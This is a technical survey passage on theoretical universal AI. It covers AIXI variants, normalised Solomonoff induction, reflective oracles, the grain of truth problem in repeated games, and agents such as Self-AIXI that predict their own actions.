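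This error is unusual because the probability of the wrong bit tends to 0, while the probability of the correct bit stays above a positive constant. The remaining probability goes to the possibility that there will be no more percepts, which an agent would value as zero reward from then on. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) suspect that the result holds for some universal semimeasures but not for all.

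### Neither mixture may dominate the other

Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's predictor either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions. *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (2013) gives this some support. For certain long strings, using one program to predict the odd bits and another to predict the even bits, each bit from those before it, takes about twice as much code as the shortest program for the whole string.

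If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the two predictors need about 1,000 bits each. The universal distribution gives the whole string a probability of at least roughly $2^{-1000}$, and this probability is the product of the probabilities from its odd and even predictions. It must therefore have an advantage of about 500 bits or more on one half. This does not prove the conjecture, because that half could be the actions, which joint AIXI does not need to predict well.

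Another mixture dominates both predictors. It is built by converting each hypothesis about whole histories into an environment, keeping the percept predictions and discarding the action predictions, and then mixing these environments with weights that only percepts can change. $M$ is one of the hypotheses, and converting it gives joint AIXI's predictor. Another hypothesis combines AIXI's mixture with some computable policy, and converting it gives AIXI's mixture. Both predictors therefore have a fixed positive initial weight in the new mixture.

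Wyeth and Hutter remark that the new mixture gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning but evaluates both by causal standards. It is probably less computable than AIXI's mixture. That mixture dominates every lower semicomputable environment, so if the conjecture is true, the new one cannot be lower semicomputable.

### Why normalisation helps

Solomonoff himself preferred to remove the missing probability by rescaling the predictions at every step:

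$$\hat M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

In the earlier example of semimeasure loss, normalisation changes the predictions from 0.6 and 0.3 to 2/3 and 1/3. The normalised predictions assume that there is a next bit. Most results about the universal distribution hold with or without normalisation, but Lattimore and colleagues found one that depends on it. If a computable rule fixes some of the bits in a sequence, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct values of those bits tends to 1, however the other bits arise.

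The proof depends on a difference between two ways a program can fail to continue a sequence correctly. It may stop printing, which no general method can detect, or it may print a wrong bit, which is easy to detect because the rule is computable. A computer can therefore list the programs that break the rule and cut off each one's output at its first wrong bit. The programs whose output is cut off at a given string $x$ have a total weight of at most about $2^{-K(x)}$. Along any infinite sequence, this weight becomes negligible compared with $M(x)$, so the right bit outweighs the wrong one. Normalisation removes the programs that stop printing, which are the only others that fail to print the right bit.

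Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. In a deterministic environment, a program can compute the next percept by waiting until one percept's probability exceeds one half, so the percepts follow a computable rule. The normalised version of joint AIXI's predictor therefore learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. This holds for every action sequence, including the adversarial ones and joint AIXI's own.

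The argument does not carry over to random environments, where no single percept shows that a program is wrong. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to such environments, but the question is open. Kusum (2026) proved a version for random rules in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, but only for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle.

### The cost of predicting one's own actions

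The 2011 proof relied on a lemma that four logicians had communicated privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a published proof. In November 2026 they gave a different proof for rules that a program can check, along with the first bounds on the speed of learning. The sum of the squared errors on the bits that the rule fixes is finite, but the sum of the errors can be infinite, even when the rule is just to repeat the previous bit. For example, if the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares would add up to about 1.64, but their sum would grow without limit.

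Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive both results from a game. Alice gradually reveals how much weight the wrong continuations have. Bob must put enough probability on the correct ones to keep the errors small, and he can never take any back. If he knew all of Alice's moves in advance, he could keep the total error to at most 1. Because he doesn't, she can wait until he has committed his probability to one branch and then add weight in another. The same difficulty arises for the universal distribution because a computer can only approximate it from below.

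AIXI's mixture avoids this problem because it never predicts actions. In a deterministic environment whose shortest program is $k$ bits long, the mixture's total error is at most about $0.7k$ plus a constant. The general bound for the normalised predictor's squared errors contains a factor of $4^k$, which is about a million for $k=10$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether this exponential growth is necessary.

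Because the errors sum to infinity, the probabilities of the correct percepts also multiply to zero. The normalised predictor can therefore become almost certain that the next reward will copy the action, yet assign zero probability to the rule holding forever. So normalisation does not restore dominance over AIXI's mixture. This matters little to an agent with geometric discounting, because its effective horizon is bounded, and its error over that horizon tends to zero as its error at each step does. In a deterministic environment, the agent therefore comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, as AIXI does.

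### A failure of prediction, not of behaviour

Wyeth and Hutter's negative theorem proves that a bad action sequence exists, but they acknowledge that it does not show joint AIXI would ever choose one. In their proof, an adversary picks the actions, and the sequence the adversary needs is uncomputable.

In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, its history would be a finite string followed by an endless run of ones. That sequence is computable, so even the unnormalised predictor would learn it. To keep making bad predictions, joint AIXI would have to keep varying its actions in an uncomputable pattern, even though choosing 0 gives no reward.

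Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to behave well either. Its policy is probably not lower semicomputable, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes. Its history may then come from a process outside its own hypothesis class, even in a computable environment, and the usual proof that a Bayesian agent learns to predict would not apply. Wyeth and Hutter would like to show that joint AIXI's predictions converge quickly on the histories it produces, in random environments as well as deterministic ones. The 2026 results of Bauwens and Kuznetsov concern arbitrary sequences, so they do not show how joint AIXI would act.

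## Can an agent reason about others as powerful as itself?

Suppose two AIXIs play a game in which each sees the other's moves. To learn to predict them, the first AIXI needs a hypothesis that describes the second. A computer can approximate the probabilities in any of AIXI's hypotheses from below. If a hypothesis never stops producing percepts, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 1, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the remaining one, and the hypothesis is computable. Such a hypothesis can therefore contain the second AIXI only if that AIXI's play is computable. That might happen in a very simple game, but AIXI is not computable in general, and Leike and Hutter proved that one version is not even limit-computable. Each agent is therefore generally harder to compute than the worlds the other can consider, so the usual guarantee of correct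 prediction does not apply.

Using more powerful hypotheses does not bring the agents into their own hypothesis class. If the hypotheses are programs with a halting oracle, no program with that oracle can compute the predictions of their mixture, so the agents are again outside the class. Kusum points out that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle, however powerful. The agents also cannot run each other's programs, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever, and neither would ever choose an action.

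### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met this difficulty before AIXI existed. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it after every round and plays a strategy that maximizes its expected payoff under its current beliefs. They proved that the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The proof assumes that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really follow, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

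The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also learning. A player's prior must include best responses to the other players' priors, and those priors must include best responses to its own. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of strategies can contain its own best responses. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Strategy $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent follows some $g_t$ does best by cooperating until the opponent is likely to defect soon, and then defecting forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But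 if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the enlarged class.

Two easy choices of class are of little use. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive weight.

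### Results that seemed to rule out a solution

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list them as follows:

- **Learnability:** the players learn to predict each other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of two actions, never lead outside the class.
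- **Purity:** for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies is one of these games. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins otherwise. A player whose opponent can predict their moves loses every round, so players who predict each other well have to randomise.

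Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, turned this into a further difficulty. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and with random payoffs an exact tie has probability zero, so the players do not randomise. Either they fail to predict each other, or one of them passes up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Foster and Young concluded that perfectly rational agents sometimes cannot learn to predict one another from their observed actions.

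### Reflective oracles

Suppose a device could report the output of any program, including programs that use the device. A program could then get the report on itself and output the opposite, so the device would be wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction with a device that answers only questions about probabilities and may answer randomly in borderline cases.

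The programs in question can flip coins and consult the oracle $O$. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It means: "On input $x$, does $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $T$ may itself consult $O$. Let $\lambda^O_T(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1, and $\lambda^O_T(0\mid x)$ the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

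$$\lambda^O_T(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers 1},\qquad \lambda^O_T(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers 0}$$

If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the oracle must answer 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0 for a threshold of 0.9. For a threshold of exactly 0.7, neither condition applies, so it may give either answer or choose at random. A program can estimate the probability to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds, and ten queries narrow the range to a width of about a thousandth.

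The definition also covers programs that may never halt. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle behaves as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8. If that number is 0.6, the probability of 0 is 0.4, so the 0.3 probability of running forever has been divided between the two outputs. This process, called completion, turns every semimeasure such a program generates into a proper probability distribution.

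A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and $r$ would be 1. If $r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and $r$ would be 0. The only consistent value is $r=1/2$. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random because that probability equals the threshold.

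This handles one troublesome program, but an oracle must handle all such programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists. Their proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to show that games have Nash equilibria.

### Matching pennies between equals

In the same work, each player chooses its action with a single query. A player with two actions, 0 and 1, refers the oracle to a program that outputs 1 with probability

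$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 for a threshold of 1/2, and action 0 otherwise.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose the first player shows heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the first player, heads is worth $q$ and tails $1-q$, so the expression above equals $q$. For the second player, heads is worth $1-p$ and tails $p$, so it equals $1-p$.

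If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the first player, who would always show heads. Then $1-p$ would be 0, the oracle would have to answer 0 to the second player, and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the first player would always show tails, the second would always show heads, and $q$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ is 1/2. The same reasoning shows that $p$ is 1/2. These probabilities form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither player flips a coin, so the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

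In general, players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. The rules of the game also don't have to list the players, because each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of a world that a program simulates.

### Building reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces AIXI's hypotheses with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Each program takes a history and an action and outputs the next percept one bit at a time.

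A hypothesis that might never halt could stall the agent, so the agent samples from its completed version instead. It starts with a threshold of 0.5 and flips a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer for that threshold. On tails, it raises the threshold to 0.75 if the oracle answers 1 or lowers it to 0.25 if the oracle answers 0, then flips again, halving the size of the change each time. If the completed probability is 0.7, the answers for the first four thresholds are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The chance of outputting 1 by then is

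$$\tfrac12+0+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}=0.6875$$

and later flips bring the total to 0.7. This procedure halts with probability 1, whatever the original program does.

The agent then mixes the completed hypotheses, giving more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as it receives percepts, as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI's mixture, this mixture is itself in the class of hypotheses being mixed, because a program with the oracle can sample from it.

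Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program with the oracle can also do the last step, choosing an action, optimally. The program can calculate each action's value to any accuracy, because discounting limits how much the distant future can add. Exact ties between values made AIXI so hard to compute. With the oracle, the agent can compare two actions by the same kind of query as in matching pennies, and if they tie, either answer will do. To choose among more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best so far.

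Reflective AIXI is therefore a program with access to the oracle. A world that contains ten other reflective AIXIs is also such a program, so it is one of the agent's hypotheses and has positive weight. The agent's hypothesis class contains every computable environment but leaves out some of the semimeasures in AIXI's mixture.

### How hard the oracle is to compute

The 2015 proof shows that an oracle exists but does not construct one. Leike and colleagues found a search that constructs a limit-computable oracle. At stage $k$, the search gives each of the first $k$ queries a provisional probability of the answer 1, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, using the provisional answers, and checks for contradictions. If it finds one, it tries other probabilities that refine those from the previous stage. If none of them works, it goes back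 a stage. Every stage has only finitely many options, so the search returns to each stage only finitely many times, and its provisional probability for each query converges to a limit.

With this oracle, reflective AIXI is limit-computable, whereas the best known bound for exact AIXI is one level higher. This is possible because a reflective oracle provides less information than a halting oracle. If a program could use any reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, it could calculate, to within any chosen margin, how the oracle that the search approaches responds to a query about the program itself. The program could then deterministically do the opposite, so no reflective oracle could answer that query correctly.

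### Learning to play a known game

The 2016 work left part of Kalai and Lehrer's original problem unfinished. Leike and colleagues stated that reflective Bayesian players would converge to equilibrium in a known repeated game, but they did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. They also wrote that each player had to know that the others were Bayesian. In August 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, constructed this class and showed that players do not need that knowledge. In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth describes the new paper as essentially a journal version of the earlier one.

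Their class consists of every strategy that a program with a given reflective oracle can follow. Because completion turns every program into a proper strategy, a computer can list the whole class. The class also contains a strategy $\zeta$ that dominates all the others:

$$\zeta\ge c_\pi\,\pi\quad\text{for every strategy }\pi\text{ in the class, with }c_\pi>0$$

$\zeta$ is hard to construct because the usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1. To turn the weighted sum into predictions, one has to divide by the probability of the history so far, which a program can approximate only from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that refers to its own code. It uses oracle queries to find the probability that its own completed version gives to the history, then divides by that probability.

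Each player uses $\zeta$ as its model of every other player and plays a best response. That best response is in the class, so $\zeta$ gives it positive weight and every player has a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is with probability 1 a time after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

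In matching pennies, players who care little about the future therefore end up showing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. It happens because the class contains programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle can assign their missing probability so that heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. The players are then indifferent, and the oracle's random answers determine their moves.

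Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the construction because the class does not satisfy purity. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round $t$ about the $t$-th program on the list and does the opposite of the answer. If a deterministic strategy is program 500, the two are certain to differ in round 500. So every deterministic strategy in the class at some point takes an action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

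Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs, so Foster and Young's theorem does not apply to their games, and the two theorems are consistent. The assumption is restrictive. There are only countably many computable numbers, so payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are computable with probability zero.

### Learning to play an unknown game

A grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players to play well in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Either could win every round, the first by always showing heads and the second by showing the opposite of the first player's sequence. But if both have dogmatic priors, which predict a reward of 0 forever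 after any departure from their current sequences, neither will ever change.

Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean for a single agent, also works for several agents. Each player's hypotheses describe its whole surroundings, including any other players. If every player uses Thompson sampling, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. This holds for every computable game with finitely many players, even if the players don't initially know that the others exist. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too.

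In the 2025 version, Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the weights must add up to exactly 1. Leike and colleagues had regarded a smaller total as unimportant, and it does little harm to a mixture. The condition matters for a Thompson sampler because it has to draw a hypothesis. If the weights add up to 0.8, it draws nothing a fifth of the time, and its behaviour is then undefined.

This equilibrium is weaker than one between players who know the game and each other's strategies. Those players would respond well even in situations that never arise, but Thompson samplers learn only about what happens as they play. Players who ruin themselves while exploring still meet the standard, as a single agent would.

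### Rules that cover only part of the data

The reflective mixture is useful even when there is only one agent. Kusum studied the version that predicts sequences of bits, written $\xi^O$, and asked how well it learns rules that determine only some of the bits. The ordinary universal distribution can fail to learn even a simple rule of this kind, such as every second bit repeating the bit before it.

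We can show that $\xi^O$ learns this rule by comparing it with a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as $\xi^O$ at odd positions and predicts a repetition with certainty at even positions. A program with the oracle can calculate these predictions, so the hypothesis is in the reflective class and $\xi^O$ dominates it. On any sequence that follows the rule, the two differ only at even positions, where the hypothesis is always right. Dominance therefore implies that the product of the probabilities $\xi^O$ gives to the correct even bits never falls below $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of the rule in bits plus a constant.

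For $k=20$, this is about one in a million, no matter how long the sequence is or how irregular its odd bits are. The normalised version of the universal distribution also learns the rule, but for that version the same product can tend to 0. The argument fails for the ordinary distribution because a hypothesis that uses the distribution's own predictions may be too hard to compute to belong to the distribution's hypothesis class.

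Kusum extends this comparison to incomplete models, which limit the probability of the next bit without fixing it. A model might specify, for example, that the probability of rain after a cloudy morning is between 0.6 and 0.8, and say nothing about clear mornings. If $\xi^O$ predicts rain with probability 0.5 after a cloudy morning, the comparison hypothesis moves this to 0.6, the nearest permitted value. Let $d_t$ be the size of this correction at step $t$, and let $K(l,u)$ be the length of a program that computes the lower and upper limits. Then for any process that respects the limits,

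$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Big]\le\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2$$

where $C$ is a constant. If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits, fewer than 3,500 predictions are expected to miss the permitted range by more than 0.1, even over an infinite sequence. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the model, whereas the best known bound for the normalised universal distribution, which covers only deterministic rules, grows exponentially.

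If the lower and upper limits are equal, the model is a random rule for selected bits, such as "every third bit is 1 with probability 0.7". $\xi^O$'s predictions for those bits converge to the correct probabilities, whatever process produces the other bits.

The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of ones at those times eventually stays in that range or arbitrarily close to it. The proof again uses a comparison hypothesis: if ones were persistently more frequent than predicted, a hypothesis that shifted these predictions slightly upwards would outperform $\xi^O$ by an unbounded margin, which dominance rules out.

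The average has to give gradually less weight to predictions near the edges of the range. Otherwise an adversary could defeat it by seeing each prediction and returning the less likely bit. Every prediction just below 1/2 would be followed by a 1, and every prediction just above 1/2 by a 0.

Any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictions of $\xi^O$ is in the reflective class. For the last theorem, Kusum constructed a modified predictor for which the converse also holds, so a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from its predictions.

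The modified predictor stores the other hypotheses' probabilities in some of its own predictions. It uses the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on as storage places, one for each pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis assigns probability $p$ to the next bit being 1 after that history, the new predictor assigns probability $\tfrac13+\tfrac13p$ to the next bit being 1 after the storage string. For example, $p=0.7$ is stored as about 0.567, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers it. Any sequence passes through at most one storage place, so the change affects at most one prediction, and the new predictor always assigns a sequence at least a third of the probability that $\xi^O$ would. It is unknown whether the other hypotheses' probabilities can be recovered from $\xi^O$ without the modification.

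These theorems are about prediction and do not show how an agent should act. But they hold no matter how the unpredicted bits arise, so they would still apply if those bits were an agent's own actions.

### Choosing and sharing an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and none is the obvious choice. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both swerve left or both swerve right. This game has three Nash equilibria: both go left, both go right, or each picks a side at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. So the theory predicts that reflective agents will play an equilibrium, but which one depends on the oracle.

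Reflective oracles vary widely. An oracle can give any answer about programs that never halt, so those answers can encode any information. According to Wyeth and colleagues, every probability measure on sequences, even an uncomputable one, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. All reflective classes contain the computable measures, but whether they share anything else is an open question. The convergence theorems still hold for every reflective oracle, and a designer can choose a limit-computable one, though the search that finds it depends on an arbitrary order of options.

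The more serious objection is that all the agents must use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle produces "both left" and the other's produces "both right", each driver predicts the other wrongly and they crash. Over many meetings they might learn each other's habits, but the theorems do not guarantee it, since a strategy that is computable with one oracle may not be computable with another. Agents that share an oracle all resolve the circular reasoning in the same way, though they still have to learn which strategies the others have chosen.

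Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is also natural for one agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings, in which case the surroundings don't need to use the oracle.

Finally, no physical computer contains a reflective oracle. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge this and expect that real systems will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, also notes that the framework does not completely solve the problem of how a predictor inside the world should form beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can be limit-computable, so real agents could approximate it with increasing accuracy. But two agents that run the search for different lengths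 of time may have different provisional answers when they have to act, in which case they would not be using the same oracle.

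## Can an agent plan while unsure of its own future actions?

AIXI's choice rule takes a maximum at every future cycle, so the agent plans as if it will certainly carry out its best action. A robot in a radioactive room cannot assume this. An alternative design predicts its own later actions, just as it predicts percepts, and optimises only its present action. People may plan this way too. Wyeth and colleagues point out that we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

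The change also avoids some wasted work. AIXI searches its whole tree of plans again before every action. Game-playing programs such as MuZero train a network to predict the actions that a search would pick, so the network stores the results of past planning.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took this idea to its limit with an agent called Self-AIXI. It has two separate mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers environments, and only percepts change its weights. The mixture $\zeta$ covers policies the agent might be following:

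$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h)$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after history $h$. A policy gains weight when it gave a high probability to the action the agent took. Self-AIXI then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

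An agent that optimises one action at a time can still solve problems that take several steps. Suppose a maze offers two options at each turn and the exit is three correct turns away. An agent that expects its later turns to be random estimates a 1/4 chance of reaching the exit after a correct first turn and no chance after a wrong one, so it turns correctly. As such choices accumulate in the history, $\zeta$ assigns them higher probability. The agent's estimates then assume better future behaviour, which improves its next choice. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

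Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both measured under $\xi$, tends to zero. One of its two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, which is another grain of truth condition. They left open which classes of policies satisfy it. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues met the condition with a reflective oracle, and a team at Google independently reached a similar result.

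The second assumption concerns actions the agent does not take. Let the shortfall after a history be the difference between the best possible value and the value of the agent's predicted behaviour. The proof requires that the expected shortfall after the worst action is at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall after the action the agent really takes, where $1+\alpha$ is less than $1/\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the agent's one-step choices are within $\beta$ of the best, its total shortfall is then less than

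$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this is $10\beta$ for $\alpha=0$ and $100\beta$ for $\alpha=0.1$. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets the condition "sensible off-policy", and conjecture that Self-AIXI's policy meets it except in some exotic cases. Wyeth, who calls the condition "reasonable off-policy", objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

### Sink or swim

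Wyeth illustrates the objection with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 in every cycle on the first island, including the cycle in which it jumps. After that it earns 1 per cycle if it swims across and 0 per cycle if it drowns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present cycle counts for a tenth of the total. If the agent gives itself a probability $p$ of swimming, jumping is worth

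$$0.1\times 0.5+0.9\,p$$

Jumping is worth more than 0.5 only if $p$ is above one half. With $p=0.4$, it is worth 0.41, so the agent stays on the island.

If the agent were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. But it never leaves land, where the policies "stay, but swim if in the water" and "stay, but sink if in the water" predict the same actions, so experience never changes their relative weights. AIXI would plan both the jump and the swim, and would expect a value of 0.95.

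The off-policy condition fails here. The shortfall is 0.6 after jumping and 0.45 after staying, a ratio of 1.33, but the condition requires a ratio below 1.11. With these payoffs, the condition fails for every $p$ at which the agent prefers to stay, so assuming it means assuming that the agent already trusts itself to swim.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* replaces the condition with exploration. Kim and Lee let Self-AIXI pick a random action with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle. With $\tau=0.01$ and two actions, every sequence of three actions keeps a probability of at least one in 8 million. The agent's total prediction error tends to zero, so its error on each such sequence does too. Kim and Lee prove that this version eventually comes within a margin of the best possible value, and that the margin depends on $\tau$. Their proof still requires the agent's own policy to be in $\zeta$.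 On the island, the agent would jump by accident after about 200 cycles on average and would then almost certainly swim. Like AIQI, it would also eventually take deadly actions by accident.

### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed an agent that has a single prior $\xi$ over whole histories, built from programs that can consult a reflective oracle. It chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i\,\Big|\,h\,a\Big]$$

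Wyeth calls this agent self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it treats the action it is considering as evidence, but it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. The oracle allows the agent's hypothesis class to include its own policy, so the usual theorem about correct prediction applies to its actions as well as its percepts.

One might expect a single prior to differ greatly from Self-AIXI's two. Wyeth showed that, with a reflective oracle, they agree up to a constant factor. Let $\psi$ be the mixture of environments and $\zeta$ the mixture of policies. A program with the oracle can generate percepts from $\psi$ and actions from $\zeta$, so their combination $\psi^{\zeta}$ is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$. In the other direction, $\xi$'s predictions of percepts form one of the environments in $\psi$, with some weight $w$, and its predictions of actions form one of the policies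 in $\zeta$, with some weight $\omega$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\psi^{\zeta}\ge w\,\omega\,\xi$$

If both weights are 1/1000, Self-AIXI's product gives every history at least a millionth of the probability that $\xi$ gives it. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. However, a constant factor matters little only for predictions along the history that actually happens. Agents choose by comparing predictions for several actions, most of which they never take, and the two priors can permanently differ in their predictions for those untaken actions.

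### Predicting one's own malfunctions

The history records the actions the robot carries out, so self-reflective AIXI learns how the robot behaves, including its faults. Suppose the radioactive room is behind a door, and the robot spills waste half the time when it goes in to clean. AIXI would go in, planning to clean properly. Self-reflective AIXI learns to predict the spills, so it values going in at 0.5 and chooses the shielded room, which gives a reward of 0.55.

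Self-reflective AIXI does not allow for corruption of the action it is currently choosing. Without the door, it keeps selecting cleaning, as AIXI did in the earlier example, whereas hardened AIXI learns not to. Similarly, if a fault always swaps two actions, self-reflective AIXI selects the one it prefers and the robot carries out the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action an agent prefers to take if it has control.

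Wyeth argues that the agent chooses well if every fault either sets the action regardless of the agent's selection or switches the selection to each other action with the same small probability. The supporting convergence result assumes that corruption gives every action some minimum probability, which Wyeth acknowledges amounts to free exploration. In the sink-or-swim example, such corruption would eventually push the agent into the water.

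### The broken self-trust theorem

Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent needs only to trust itself. Let $\psi$ now be the true environment, which the theorem assumes is deterministic, and let $\pi_S$ be the policy of self-reflective AIXI. The theorem states that for every margin $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal if

$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

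The agent must be nearly certain that it is self-reflective AIXI acting in the true environment. If its predictions are right after every possible history, each estimate is the true value of taking an action and then following the agent's own policy. If the agent also picks the action with the highest estimate after every history, changing a single action cannot improve its policy. With discounted rewards, such a policy is optimal.

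Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken. The proof expands the agent's estimate for an action into the value of the best next action, then the best action after that, and so on. But an agent can underestimate actions it would never take, and the expansion is wrong for those actions.

In the island example, suppose the agent gives 99 percent of its prior weight to the correct hypothesis, under which it always stays and jumping has probability zero. When the agent considers jumping and treats the jump as evidence, it discards this hypothesis and relies on the hypotheses that make up the remaining 1 percent. If it sinks 60 percent of the time under those, the agent again values jumping at 0.41. Raising the 99 percent to 99.9999 percent does not change this value. The agent therefore meets the theorem's condition for any $\delta$, however small, and still falls 0.45 short of the optimum, so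 the theorem cannot hold without some further restriction on the prior. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

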